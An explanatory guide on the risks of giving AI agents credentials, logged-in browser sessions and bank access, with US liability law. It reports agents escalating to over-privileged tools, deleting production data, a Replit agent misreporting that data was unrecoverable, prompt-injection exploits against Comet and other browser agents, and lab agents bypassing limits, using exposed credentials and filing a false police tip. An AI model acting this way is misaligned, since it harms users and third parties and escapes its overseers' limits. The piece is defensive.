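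The study counted a task against a model if the model used a powerful tool while an untried narrow one was still available. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Infrastructure tasks produced some of the highest rates, including 46.4% for DeepSeek-v3.2. Yang and colleagues suggest that models treat powerful operations as normal when troubleshooting servers.

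The models were much less careful after a failure. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 tasks, but turned to one in 13 tasks after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the tasks on eight models and included a version without errors for the three they ran locally. Two of those three, both Qwen models, used powerful tools in only 8.1% and 6.1% of tasks when nothing failed. With errors, they turned to one too early in 56.6% and 63.4% of tasks. At PocketOS, a credential problem in staging similarly led the agent to look for another token. Narrow credentials cause more failed requests, which can make an agent more inclined to look for a broader credential, so they work best when there is no broader one for the agent to find.

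The rerun also shows that the 30% figure understates the problem. Once an agent has tried all three narrow tools, the benchmark stops counting its use of a powerful tool as overreach, even though each narrow tool would have worked on a second attempt. By that measure Kimi K2.5 overreached in 18.0% of tasks, but it used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3%. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 were 1.5% and 7.9%. Sonnet usually tried each narrow tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, which left about 80% of tasks unfinished. That may annoy the owner of a cloud account, but it is better than an agent turning to a powerful tool.

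The rerun did not reproduce all of the published rates. Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell from 55.9% to 12.9%, perhaps partly because the two teams ran it differently. Both studies used simulated tools, and neither includes the newest models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about any agent on sale today. The effect of failure is harder to dismiss because it appears across several model families.

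Telling agents to be careful helps somewhat. Parkinson and colleagues added a label to each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10", and an instruction to prefer minimal permissions and retry before escalating. With both, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. Labels alone mostly got models to try the narrow tools first and escalate afterwards. General safety training didn't reliably teach models to choose narrower tools. Yang and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests raised its rate of over-privileged choices from 50.4% to 60.7%. Owners can use labels and instructions, but the credential should still block the powerful tool.

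### Long-lived or expiring tokens

A token that never expires is convenient because nothing breaks, but every copy of it also stays usable, and people leave copies in many places. Ganesan cites a survey that found 28.65 million newly leaked secrets in public GitHub repositories in 2025. Of these, 24,008 were in configuration files for MCP servers, and 2,117 of those still worked. He also describes a 2025 attack in which malicious versions of Nx, a software package for developers, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The malware used the AI coding tools already installed on those machines to search for the credentials.

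Tokens that expire quickly leave fewer working credentials for an agent to find. According to Parkinson and colleagues, a GitHub App can issue tokens that last an hour and work only in named repositories with named permissions. Railway's MCP server also issues short-lived tokens and leaves none on the user's disk. If Crane's domain token had expired when he finished changing domains, the token the agent found in that file would not have worked.

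The main drawback of short-lived tokens is that they can expire before a long task finishes, causing it to fail halfway. Something therefore has to issue new ones, and it needs a lasting credential to do so. The owner must keep that credential where the agent can't read it, because otherwise the agent could issue itself any token it wanted.

Parkinson and colleagues suggest shorter lifetimes for more powerful permissions, with up to 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. In their simulated example, an agent repairing a build first reads the code, asks for write access only once it has found the fault, and gives it up six minutes later when the repair is done. If it had asked for both permissions at the start, it would have held write access for 20 minutes. Holding permissions for less time limits how long a malicious instruction can exploit them. It does little to prevent harm from a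 single bad request, since nine seconds is well within the shortest lifetime anyone proposes.

### Credentials bound to hardware or to one task

To replace tokens that anyone can copy and use, Ganesan proposes giving agents something closer to a passkey, the sign-in method in which a device proves its identity with a secret key that never leaves it. His design, the Agent Authenticator, would work like this:

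1. A separate program on the computer creates a key pair for one agent and one service. It keeps the private key in secure hardware, such as the security chip in a laptop.
2. The user signs a mandate with their own passkey. The mandate lists the services and actions the agent may use, which actions need fresh approval and when the permission ends.
3. When the agent wants to act, the program checks the request against the mandate and signs it. The harness takes the service's address from the actual network connection, so a tricked model can't have a request signed for a different site.
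4. The service checks the signature and issues a short-lived access token tied to that key.

On the user's own computer, the credential lasts until the mandate expires or someone revokes it. An agent running in the cloud gets a credential for a single task. An agent may pass work to another agent if the mandate allows it, but only with the same or narrower permissions.

The design would prevent several of the failures described so far. Malware that copied the access token couldn't use it from another machine, because it wouldn't have the key. An agent wouldn't find a token in an unrelated file, at least for services that had adopted the scheme. Under a mandate for changing domains, the program would also have refused a request to delete a volume. The design is inconvenient because every pair of agent and service has to be registered, and because users get approval requests on their phones.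 It is also unfinished, so its benefits are still only expected, and Ganesan's security analysis is an informal argument.

None of this prevents a wrong action that the credential allows. Ganesan acknowledges that an attacker who controls what the agent reads can still misuse the services in its mandate. The agent can also do harm by mistake, without an attacker. Suppose the shop owner signs a mandate that lets the agent delete old server logs, and the agent mistakes last month's payment records for old logs. It would delete the records even though the key is in hardware, the mandate is current and the signature is valid.

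Rashidi's survey cites a study in which agents took harmless-looking actions beyond what the user had asked for at rates of up to 17.1%. Rashidi says that none of the access-control papers he reviewed deals with this. The gap is partly a limit of access control itself, because a credential that allows an agent to delete logs doesn't prevent it from mistaking something else for a log.

Abdelwahab overlooks this problem when he writes that an agent can't "go rogue" on Railway's MCP server because it has a fixed set of tools. Yang and colleagues also gave their agents a fixed set of tools.

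### Keeping production out of reach

The PocketOS agent was working in staging, but it found a token that also worked in production. The surest way to keep staging and production apart is to use separate accounts and store no production credentials on any machine where the staging agent runs.

The problem predates the PocketOS incident. In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform for building apps, deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin during a freeze on changes. The agent told him he couldn't restore the data, but he could. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones.

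Separation takes money and effort. Alexey Grigorev, founder of the course platform DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code to move a second website to AWS in a case that made the news in March 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude advised him against putting both sites on the same infrastructure, but he decided that a separate setup wasn't worth it. He managed the servers with Terraform, a program that can build or destroy a whole cloud setup from a written description. Fortune (2026) reports that a small setup mistake on a new laptop left the automation unable to identify which parts were live. A cleanup meant to remove duplicates destroyed the network, the services, the recovery snapshots and the database, which held years of course data.

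Grigorev got the database back, as he recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*. Rootly's interview with him, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, notes that he knows Terraform well enough to teach it. The agent gave him good advice about the architecture and he overruled it, so the blame is divided differently than at PocketOS, but in both cases a cleanup job could reach the live database.

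The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption to an AWS service in December 2025 by deleting and recreating an environment. Amazon called the incident user error and said the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. The disagreement hardly matters for choosing credentials, because in both accounts the agent had permission to delete a live environment.

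An agent kept out of production has trouble diagnosing problems that occur only there. The shop's agent, for example, can't find out why the site is down from a staging copy that works. Letting it read the live logs and metrics is a sensible compromise, although logs can contain customers' details and text typed by strangers. The agent can then propose a repair and test it in staging, and the owner applies it to the live site. Waiting for the owner makes each outage longer, particularly at night.

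Access to the source code can also give an agent access to production, because many teams have their hosting service automatically deploy every change to the main branch. On Railway, administrators can hide an environment's settings and logs from other team members, but those members can still deploy to it by pushing code. An agent with the same access could break the site without a cloud key. The owner can prevent this by allowing the agent only to propose changes, which the owner then merges personally. This is one of the approvals worth keeping.

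### Delayed deletion and backups elsewhere

After the PocketOS incident, Railway changed its API so that all deletions wait 48 hours and the customer can undo them in the meantime. It also delayed the deletion of backups. This is probably the least burdensome protection in this area, because the agent can keep its permissions and the owner doesn't have to approve anything. The drawbacks are modest. Deleted data takes up space for two more days, and a script that expects it to be gone immediately may not work correctly. Anyone who needs to erase personal data promptly also has to wait.

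A 48-hour delay before deletion is enough only if somebody notices the problem in that time. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday afternoon, so such a delay would have ended on Sunday afternoon. Crane noticed almost at once because his customers depend on the system. A business that is closed at weekends could notice too late, and so could anyone whose agent deleted something they rarely look at.

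The delay also covers only deletions made through Railway's controls. One Railway customer's live database was emptied by a DROP command, which is an instruction sent directly to the database. The customer asked for the kind of recovery that PocketOS got, in the company forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. A reply explained that the two cases were very different, because PocketOS's agent had deleted a volume and Railway keeps safeguards for that. An agent with the database password can therefore destroy the contents while leaving the volume intact. Before relying on a grace period, an owner should check which kinds of deletion it covers and whether the agent's credential can shorten it or turn it off.

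When the delay doesn't apply or has run out, backups can restore the data, provided the agent can't delete them too. Crane complained that Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the data. Grigorev's snapshots disappeared along with his database. A copy at another site, which neither Crane nor his agent could reach, saved PocketOS.

An owner can arrange the same thing by sending copies to a second account, ideally with a different provider, using a credential that can add new backups but can't delete or overwrite old ones. The owner keeps the credential that can delete backups off any machine the agent uses. This means paying for storage twice and managing another account, and restoring from a distant copy takes longer than clicking "undo". The owner also has to test a restore occasionally to check that the copies work. Because the agent can't delete old backups, the owner has to do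 it or set a rule that removes them after a fixed period.

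## Letting an agent browse websites while the user is logged in

The shop owner can give an agent a token that only lets it read one repository, or an AWS role that expires in an hour. The database dashboard has no equivalent, so to let the agent use the dashboard, the owner has to give it access to the whole account.

The Substack newsletter aicentral compares three popular products that place an agent inside the user's logged-in sessions. Perplexity's Comet is a complete browser with a built-in assistant. Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, an extension with more than seven million downloads, reads the open tab and acts in services where the user is logged in. OpenAI's Codex extension, launched in May 2026, lets a coding agent work in several tabs at once.

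### What the agent gets from the browser

A token usually gives access to one service, but a browser may be logged in to dozens. An owner who wants help with the dashboard may also be giving the agent access to their email, their suppliers' ordering systems and the shop's social media accounts.

One session can also give an agent access to many systems, because companies often use single sign-on, which lets an employee log in once and then enter every workplace service. United Nations University warns that Comet runs with the employee's logged-in sessions and any administrator access they have to cloud services. It also objects that Comet leaves no separate audit trail, so auditors will attribute the agent's actions to the employee.

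Websites can't do much about this because the agent's clicks look like the user's. Some sites look for signs of automation, and some banks try to block agents, but an agent working in the user's own browser on the user's own computer is hard to tell apart from the user.

### How an agent carries information between sites

Browsers normally enforce a rule called the same-origin policy, which stops a script from one website from reading what another website has sent to the same browser. This is why people can safely have their bank open in one tab and a dubious games site in the next. The games site may get the browser to send the bank a request, but its script can't read the reply.

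The same-origin policy restricts websites' scripts, but not an agent that reads the screen and types as the user would. If the user asks the agent to copy an order number from an email into a supplier's form, the agent reads one site and writes to another. Users want agents for this kind of work, but an attacker can exploit the same ability through a hostile page. Although the page's own script can't read the user's mail, the attacker can get it by persuading the agent to open the mailbox and bring back what it finds.

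### How prompt injection works

Prompt injection can work without a bug in the browser. When the shop owner asks the agent to summarize a web page, the page is added to the context window with the request. If someone has put an instruction in the page, the model may follow it and return a tool call, such as a request to open another site, which the harness carries out in the owner's session. This works because, as Willison explains, the model can't reliably distinguish the owner's instructions from anyone else's.

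Programmers dealt with a similar problem in databases by sending commands and data separately, so that a database doesn't run a customer's name as a command. Language models have no such separation, and labels like the ones Codex uses only work if the model follows them. Telling the model to ignore every instruction on a page wouldn't work, because web pages are full of instructions an agent should follow, such as which form fields to fill in.

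An attacker can plant instructions in an email rather than on a website. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test of Atlas, OpenAI's AI browser, in which the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While working on it, the agent came across an email containing planted instructions, followed them and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of writing the reply. Planted text can also remain after the session ends if the agent saves it to its memory.

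### Tests on Comet and five other products

Before launching Comet, Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to attack it. The testers mapped how the assistant's tools could move data between the user's computer and Perplexity's servers. They then built web pages containing planted text and had a user ask the assistant to summarize them. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes five exploits from the April 2025 audit, each of which sent the user's Gmail messages to a server the testers controlled. The planted text was disguised as directions for writing the summary, a security check, a system message or a request from the user.

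Trail of Bits doesn't report how often the exploits worked. It did find that a trivial change to the wording of one exploit made the agent recognize it as a fraud. This means an agent can pass a test with one version of an attack and fall for a nearly identical one.

Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, replied that the audit had helped the company find and close these gaps before launch. Other researchers soon found more gaps. In 2025, *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib of Brave, reported another injection vulnerability in Comet. Brave makes a competing browser and is building its own agent. In October 2025, the browser security company LayerX disclosed an attack on Comet that used a malicious link, according to aicentral.

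LayerX also tried the same attack on six products, and published the results on 29 June 2026. The user asked the agent to play a game on a web page. The game rewarded answers that would be wrong in real life, and the agent had to copy login details from the user's GitHub repository to win. All six agents copied the details and gave them to the attacker. The login details were in a plain text file that LayerX had set up for the test, so nobody lost anything.

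| Product | Vendor notified | Outcome, according to LayerX |
|---|---|---|
| Comet (Perplexity) | 20 October 2025 | Closed or ignored |
| ChatGPT Atlas (OpenAI) | 30 October 2025 | Fixed |
| Fellou | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Genspark Browser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Sigma Browser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Claude in Chrome (Anthropic) | 26 January 2026 | Patch failed |

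LayerX thinks the game led the agents to act as if they were in a fictional world where their safety rules didn't apply. This may be right, but LayerX doesn't describe a test in which a page asked for the same file without the game, so the agents might have handed it over anyway. The findings are also older than their publication date suggests, since LayerX had notified five of the six vendors by the end of October 2025. LayerX sells protection against this kind of attack, which gives it a reason to publicize failures. Even so, it is a bad result that products from six different companies all failed.

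### What a success rate tells a user

Neither test shows users how often an attack would work. Anthropic reported in 2025 that new safeguards had cut the success rate of its test attacks on its browser agent from 23.6% to 11.2%. Those figures are out of date because Anthropic has replaced the models several times since.

A newer figure would be useful only with details of the test, including who wrote the attacks and whether those attackers could adapt to the defenses. Most of the 12 published defenses in the October 2025 study looked strong until attackers adapted to them. It also matters whether the developer tested the bare model or the finished product with its filters and confirmation prompts.

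The number of attempts matters just as much. If each hostile page has a probability p of succeeding and the agent meets n of them independently, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each malicious page has a 1% chance of succeeding, the agent resists 100 in a row only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

| Success rate per hostile page | 10 encounters | 100 encounters | 1,000 encounters |
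|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2% | 69.5% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

The same test can therefore yield very different success rates. If single attempts against an agent succeed 1% of the time, its developer could report that figure or report that an attacker who gets 100 tries succeeds 63% of the time.

The formula counts only encounters with hostile pages, and most pages aren't hostile, so one person might take years to reach 100. Encounters also aren't independent. An agent that has resisted a certain attack once will probably resist it again, which makes the true risk lower than the formula's estimate. But an attacker can buy the same product, practice on it in private and publish only the version that works, so the first encounter with that page could be far more dangerous than the average encounter.

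### Whether developers can eliminate the problem

OpenAI writes in its post on Atlas that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and concedes that firm security guarantees are hard to give. Fortune (2025) reported the statement alongside research in which Brave warned that all AI browsers are vulnerable.

OpenAI tries to find attacks before criminals do, using a language model it trained to attack the browser agent. The attacking model proposes some planted text, and a simulator returns what the agent would do in response, along with the agent's reasoning, which outsiders can't see. The attacking model then revises the text and tries again. OpenAI says this has uncovered attacks that lead the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps, and that some use strategies its human testers had missed. It then trains the agent to resist the attacks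 it finds.

This should make attacks harder and more expensive, but OpenAI doesn't publish the attacks' success rate from before or after the training, so users can't judge how much it has helped. They should assume that an attack will occasionally work and limit what the agent can do when one does.

### Defenses for browsing and what they cost

| Choice | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
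| Logged-out browsing | Use of the user's accounts | The agent can't do anything that needs a login |
| Separate browser profile | Use of sessions in the user's main profile | Logging in again and looking after a second profile |
| List of allowed sites | Visits to sites the user hasn't chosen | Tasks fail when they need a site that isn't on the list |
| Confirmation before sending or buying | Messages and purchases that the user notices are wrong | The user has to stay nearby and read each request |
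| Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions | Planted text that tries to start a new action | The agent can't change its plan in response to what it reads |

Logged-out browsing is the best default. OpenAI recommends it for Atlas whenever the task doesn't need an account. It's enough for looking up error messages, comparing prices or reading documentation. A hostile page can still get the agent to give the owner bad advice, but it can't get the agent to open the owner's email. However, many people bought a browser agent to handle tasks in their accounts, and those tasks require logging in.

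For those tasks, a separate profile is a good compromise. Each browser profile has its own cookies, so the owner can create one for the agent and log in only to the database dashboard. If Trail of Bits' planted text had directed an agent in such a profile to Gmail, the agent would have found a login page. The protection weakens as the owner adds accounts to the profile, and one single sign-on login can open many accounts at once. An agent that can also run commands on the computer may be able to read the main profile's files.

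A list of allowed sites keeps the agent off an attacker's website, and stops it from sending data there if the product checks every request against the list. It gives less protection against text planted on sites the user trusts. Almost anyone would allow Gmail, but in OpenAI's test, a planted email in the user's inbox led the agent to send a resignation letter from the same account. The shop's dashboard seems safer because strangers can't edit it, but it might display customers' names and messages, which could contain planted text.

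OpenAI designs its agents to ask for confirmation before certain consequential actions, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. This would stop the resignation letter, provided the user read the request. In the exploits against Comet, however, the agent passed the messages to the attacker by opening web pages and submitting text to them, without buying anything or sending an email. LayerX therefore wants agents to ask before they *read* data from a logged-in service. That would catch more attacks, but someone who uses an agent to sort email would get a request every few minutes and soon stop reading them.

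The most thorough option is to keep web text from determining which actions the agent takes. Suppose the owner wants the price of a larger database plan added to a budget spreadsheet. One model receives only the owner's request and writes a fixed plan to open the pricing page, extract the price and enter it in a specific cell. A second model reads the page but has no tools, and the program running the plan accepts only a number from it. Planted text telling the agent to open the owner's mailbox then has no effect, because that step isn't in the plan and the model that read the text can't open anything.

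The page can still supply a false price, so the design protects the choice of actions better than their content. A bigger drawback is that it suits only tasks that can be planned in advance. It doesn't suit "Find out why the site is down", because the agent has to choose each step based on what it has just read. The developer also has to build the system, since a user can't add it to Comet or Claude in Chrome.

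Users can do something similar by hand, though. The owner could have one agent research the error in a logged-out session. After reading its answer, the owner could give a second agent, in a separate profile, a short instruction to carry out on the dashboard. This takes a few extra minutes and keeps the forum thread out of the session that can delete orders. The instruction should be specific. OpenAI warns against requests like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because broad instructions make it easier for planted text to influence the agent.

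### Harm to other people's websites

Keeping the agent logged out protects the user's accounts but not the websites the agent visits. Many public forms accept submissions from anyone, and agents have submitted some they shouldn't have.

According to PJ Media's opinion piece *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), a State Department official confirmed that an Anthropic model had submitted 19 US visa applications in August 2025 and one more in May 2026. Anthropic told officials about them in October 2026. Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police* adds that the applications were incomplete and that the department never processed them.

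Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases of this kind, though it doesn't name the agencies involved. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes one in which a research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. After the copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it, the model submitted the real form. In another test, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission, but it submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page.

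In the most disturbing case, on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, including one about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. It filled in the page's police tip form, claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page didn't describe a suspect. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was producing example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

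The police department's spam filter caught the tip, so no detective spent time on it. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and notified the police on 7 October. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. That seems fair, because a better-worded tip might have reached investigators months before anyone could tell them it was false.

Nobody had planted instructions for the agents in these cases. Anthropic attributes most of the behavior in its report to persistence, meaning the model worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. Many of the cases began with an unclear or impossible task. Claude Mythos 5, for example, avoided a state agency's data fee by using an access token that the agency's public dashboard gives to every visitor. Anthropic's own web tool had a length limit, partly to block injection attacks, and several models used link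 shorteners to get around it. Defenses against outsiders therefore also have to hold when the agent itself tries to bypass them to finish a task.

OpenAI's review of its agents has turned up far more cases. By 26 September 2026 it had notified more than 100 organizations, according to Infobae's *OpenAI notificó a más de 100 organizaciones sobre la actividad maliciosa* (2026). OpenAI sends a notice when a model has bypassed security controls without permission or disrupted a service. It also sends one when it isn't sure whether data was meant to be public, so a notice doesn't mean that the agents saw private information. The activity included using exposed credentials, getting around access controls and posting unwanted content on other people's sites. Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some models "did not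 have the ideal restrictions applied".

Some of the tasks were dull, and one agent that accessed an Australian government site without authorization was researching public spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for the June access and for how it handled its response. It found the activity in mid-August and notified the four agencies involved between 10 and 24 September. Infobae reports that the agents didn't access any individual medical or criminal records.

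Small websites also had to clean up. Fortune (2026) reports that agents edited a high school teacher's chemistry wiki close to 30 times, leaving links to help each other with their tasks. They also requested one page of Vanderbilt University's website tens of thousands of times, which left someone's access key in a log that anyone could read. A separate Fortune (2026) report describes how moderators on a German wiki began deleting the agents' pages in June, and an agent responded by directing the others to a backup page.

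In all these cases, the laboratories were training, testing or internally using their own agents. The cases show how agents can behave, but not how often customers' agents behave that way, and nobody has said how many comparable runs ended without trouble. Anthropic considers the more serious incidents in its cybersecurity tests unlikely in ordinary use, because it had told the models in those tests to carry out attacks. That argument is weaker for the incidents involving the forms and the data fee, because customers also ask agents to fill in forms and look up statistics.

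Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it is satisfied that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. It has also built tools to block the behavior. They stopped every reported case in Anthropic's tests, but they haven't yet been shown to work on cases Anthropic hasn't seen. According to Search Engine Journal, the report doesn't announce any changes to web access in Anthropic's products for customers. Users should therefore tell the agent which forms it may submit, and to stop and report back if a page doesn't load or a site refuses a request. These instructions matter even more when the user is logged in. The false tip in Philadelphia was anonymous, but on a site where the user has an account, the agent would have submitted it in the user's name.

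## Connecting an agent to financial accounts, and who bears a loss

An agent that submits the wrong form while logged in to a bank can send the user's money to a stranger. The user may not get it back, because US law gives customers much less protection once they have handed over their login. How much is at risk depends largely on how the user connects the agent.

### Four ways to connect an agent to money

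Suppose the shop owner wants help matching invoices to payments and ordering supplies. There are four ways to give an agent access, listed here from least authority to most:

| Connection | What the agent can do | What the bank can see | How access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported statements | Read past transactions | A download by the customer | The owner deletes the files and the agent's copies |
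| Read-only open-banking connection | Read balances and new transactions | Which company is collecting the data | The owner withdraws consent, though copies may remain |
| Payment card with a spending limit | Buy things, up to the limit | The amount and the seller, but usually not who chose the purchase | The owner locks or cancels the card |
| The owner's bank login | Almost anything the owner can do online, including transfers | Activity under the owner's name, unless the bank detects automation | The owner changes the password, ends open sessions, removes trusted devices and tells the bank |

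Exported statements are enough for matching invoices. The owner has to download new ones every month, and the agent can still leak what it reads, but it can't spend anything.

In open banking, a bank shares a customer's data with another company, usually through an OAuth grant limited to the accounts the customer picks. Plaid and Akoya run such services. Wells Fargo's *Connect Account Information Terms and Conditions* covers businesses as well as consumers, so a shop could share its account data this way too.

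The read-only limit is reliable only if the bank enforces it. The brokerage Charles Schwab is building a Model Context Protocol connection for outside agents. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* points out that the limit will come from the permissions Schwab sets, not from the protocol. With that limit in place, even an agent misled by planted text can't use the connection to move money.

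A card with a spending limit lets the agent buy things and caps the loss. If the limit is $200 a month and the owner doesn't check the card for six months, the agent can waste at most $1,200. With an ordinary card saved in an agent's app, the only cap is the card's credit limit or the balance behind it.

The bank login gives the agent by far the most power because it lets the agent do anything the customer can, as a legal update in the National Law Review notes. If the agent can also read the customer's email, it may be able to collect login codes. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Meta's claim that its assistant Muse keeps passwords and payment details in secure storage and uses them without seeing them. This should make it harder for a hostile page to extract the password, but the agent could still make a bad transfer once logged in.

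Banks already offer people a safer way to share account access. Under Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026, effective from May), a customer can appoint a delegate, who gets a separate username and password and may be limited to viewing the account. A similar login would give an agent its own identity at the bank.

### What US banks did in October and November 2026

Meta launched Muse in September 2026, and within weeks several large banks announced how they would handle agents that log in as customers.

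| Institution | Position on agents that use a customer's login | Where the position comes from |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks them | Chief executive, 13 October, and a spokeswoman |
| Citigroup | Doesn't permit them | Bank statement, 16 October |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks them | Chief executive, 16 October |
| Bank of America | Limits their access while it works out who is liable | Interview on CNBC, 14 October |
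| Morgan Stanley | Blocks them | Unnamed sources |
| Wells Fargo | Allows them at the customer's risk, but may block particular tools | Terms effective 24 November |

JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup still allow customers to share read-only data through open-banking providers. According to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts*, Bank of America wants a person to approve any money leaving an account and is working with agent companies so that customers can trace funds an agent has moved.

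Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), a summary of the new terms for customers, says the bank may treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer, who is responsible for managing the tool's access. Anyone who keeps using online banking after 24 November accepts these terms. According to the National Law Review's account of the full clause, customers use agents at their own risk, every transaction an agent starts counts as authorized, and the bank has no duty to monitor what agents do.

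Chase's updated terms, effective 1 January 2027, have a similar clause. A customer who gives an agent access authorizes everything the agent does, and Chase will treat the agent's instructions as the customer's own. Chase is blocking these agents while also making customers responsible for any that get through, so a successful login doesn't mean that the bank accepts the arrangement.

### What Axios reported and what the banks confirmed

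On 22 October, the news outlet Axios reported that banks were finding outside agents at work in customers' accounts. Its reporter, Madison Mills, explained the findings in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. In many cases, customers had given an agent their username and password. In others, agents appeared to have done things nobody had authorized, such as calling a bank to complain without consulting the account holder.

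The claims about unauthorized actions came from unnamed people at or close to the banks. Reuters separately confirmed with two unnamed sources that major banks were blocking agents, which is a different claim. Morgan Stanley said publicly that it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, confirmed that his firm blocks agents, but said in Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps after report* that there are "not many" attempts. The National Law Review puts the number at 10 to 20 a week.

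None of this shows that losses are widespread. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* notes that there are no confirmed reports of customers losing money from the activity it describes. A banking source told Reuters that banks usually detect and block transactions by agents using customers' logins. That is somewhat reassuring, but banks can't know how many agents they have mistaken for customers.

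### Who bears a loss under US law

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, the federal rule that implements it, govern most disputes over electronic transfers from US consumer accounts. They cover only accounts that people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so who bears a loss from the shop's business account would depend mostly on state commercial law and the owner's contract with the bank. A separate law generally limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorized use to $50.

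Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the customer initiates it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. A customer who reports a lost or stolen card or password within two business days of discovering the loss is liable for at most $50. Reporting later can raise this to $500. If an unauthorized transfer appears on a statement and the customer doesn't report it within 60 days, their liability for transfers made after that may be unlimited. Carelessness alone doesn't increase the customer's liability.

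This protection largely disappears when the customer has given someone else the login. The definition of an unauthorized transfer excludes transfers by a person to whom the customer gave a card, password or other means of access, until the customer tells the bank that this person is no longer authorized. The official commentary on Regulation E applies the exclusion even to people who exceed their instructions. If a customer gives a relative the password to pay one bill and the relative takes $2,000, the customer bears the whole loss. If a thief obtains the password through fraud or robbery, the thief's transfers still count as unauthorized.

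A bank can't use a contract to take these rights away, because the Act prohibits agreements that waive them. Wells Fargo's May agreement makes customers solely responsible for everything a delegate does, including transactions they "did not want or intend", but only where the law allows it. The new clauses on AI agents have the same limit. If Regulation E counts a transfer as unauthorized, neither Wells Fargo nor Chase can use its contract to make the customer pay for it.

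The clauses may still matter a good deal because they apply to business accounts, which Regulation E doesn't protect, and because a bank could cite them as evidence that a customer knowingly gave the agent authority. It is unclear how much weight a court would give that evidence.

It is also unclear how rules written about people apply to software. A court could treat the agent as the customer's tool and find that the customer initiated the transfer. It could instead find that the customer gave the login to the company running the agent, in which case the exclusion would apply. The customer would probably bear the loss either way, at least when no outsider was involved.

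### A $2,000 transfer that goes wrong

Suppose the shop owner has given an agent the login to a personal account, and $2,000 goes to the wrong person.

**The agent misreads an instruction.** The owner asks it to pay a roofer $2,000, and it pays someone else with a similar name. The owner wanted the agent to make a payment, and the bank carried out the request it received. The owner will therefore probably bear the loss, unless the recipient returns the money or the agent's maker agrees to cover it.

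**The agent exceeds its instruction.** The owner asks only for a list of unpaid bills, and the agent pays one that was meant for a previous tenant. The owner will probably bear this loss too. They could argue that the commentary discusses people who had some authority to make transfers, whereas this agent was only supposed to read. That argument looks weak, because the exclusion itself depends on whether the customer handed over the means of access.

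**An outsider manipulates the agent.** A criminal emails an invoice containing instructions for the agent, and the agent follows them and sends $2,000 to the criminal's account. Who bears the loss is least settled in this case. The owner can argue that the criminal caused the transfer, had no authority to make it and was never given the password. The bank can reply that the owner willingly gave the password to the agent that requested the transfer.

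The owner can compare the transfer to one made by a criminal who tricked a customer into revealing a password, which counts as unauthorized. The bank can compare it to one that a criminal persuaded the customer to send personally. Regulation E generally doesn't help in that case, because the customer initiated the transfer. A manipulated agent falls somewhere between the two. An owner who reported the transfer promptly would lose at most $50 of the $2,000 if they won the argument, and all of it if the bank won.

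Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* says customers are highly unlikely to get their money back if an agent does something wrong, because they handed over the login voluntarily. That seems right when the agent makes a mistake or oversteps its instructions, but too sweeping when someone manipulates the agent. According to The Paypers, officials believe the law may need clarifying on how customers authorize autonomous systems and who is liable when something goes wrong.

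An owner who no longer trusts an agent should change the password and tell the bank, preferably in writing, that the agent is no longer authorized. Once the bank has received this notice, the exclusion for handed-over logins stops applying. The National Law Review advises banks to prepare for such notices by recording the agent's name and provider and being able to reset passwords and registered devices on request.

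### Security, control and cheap deposits

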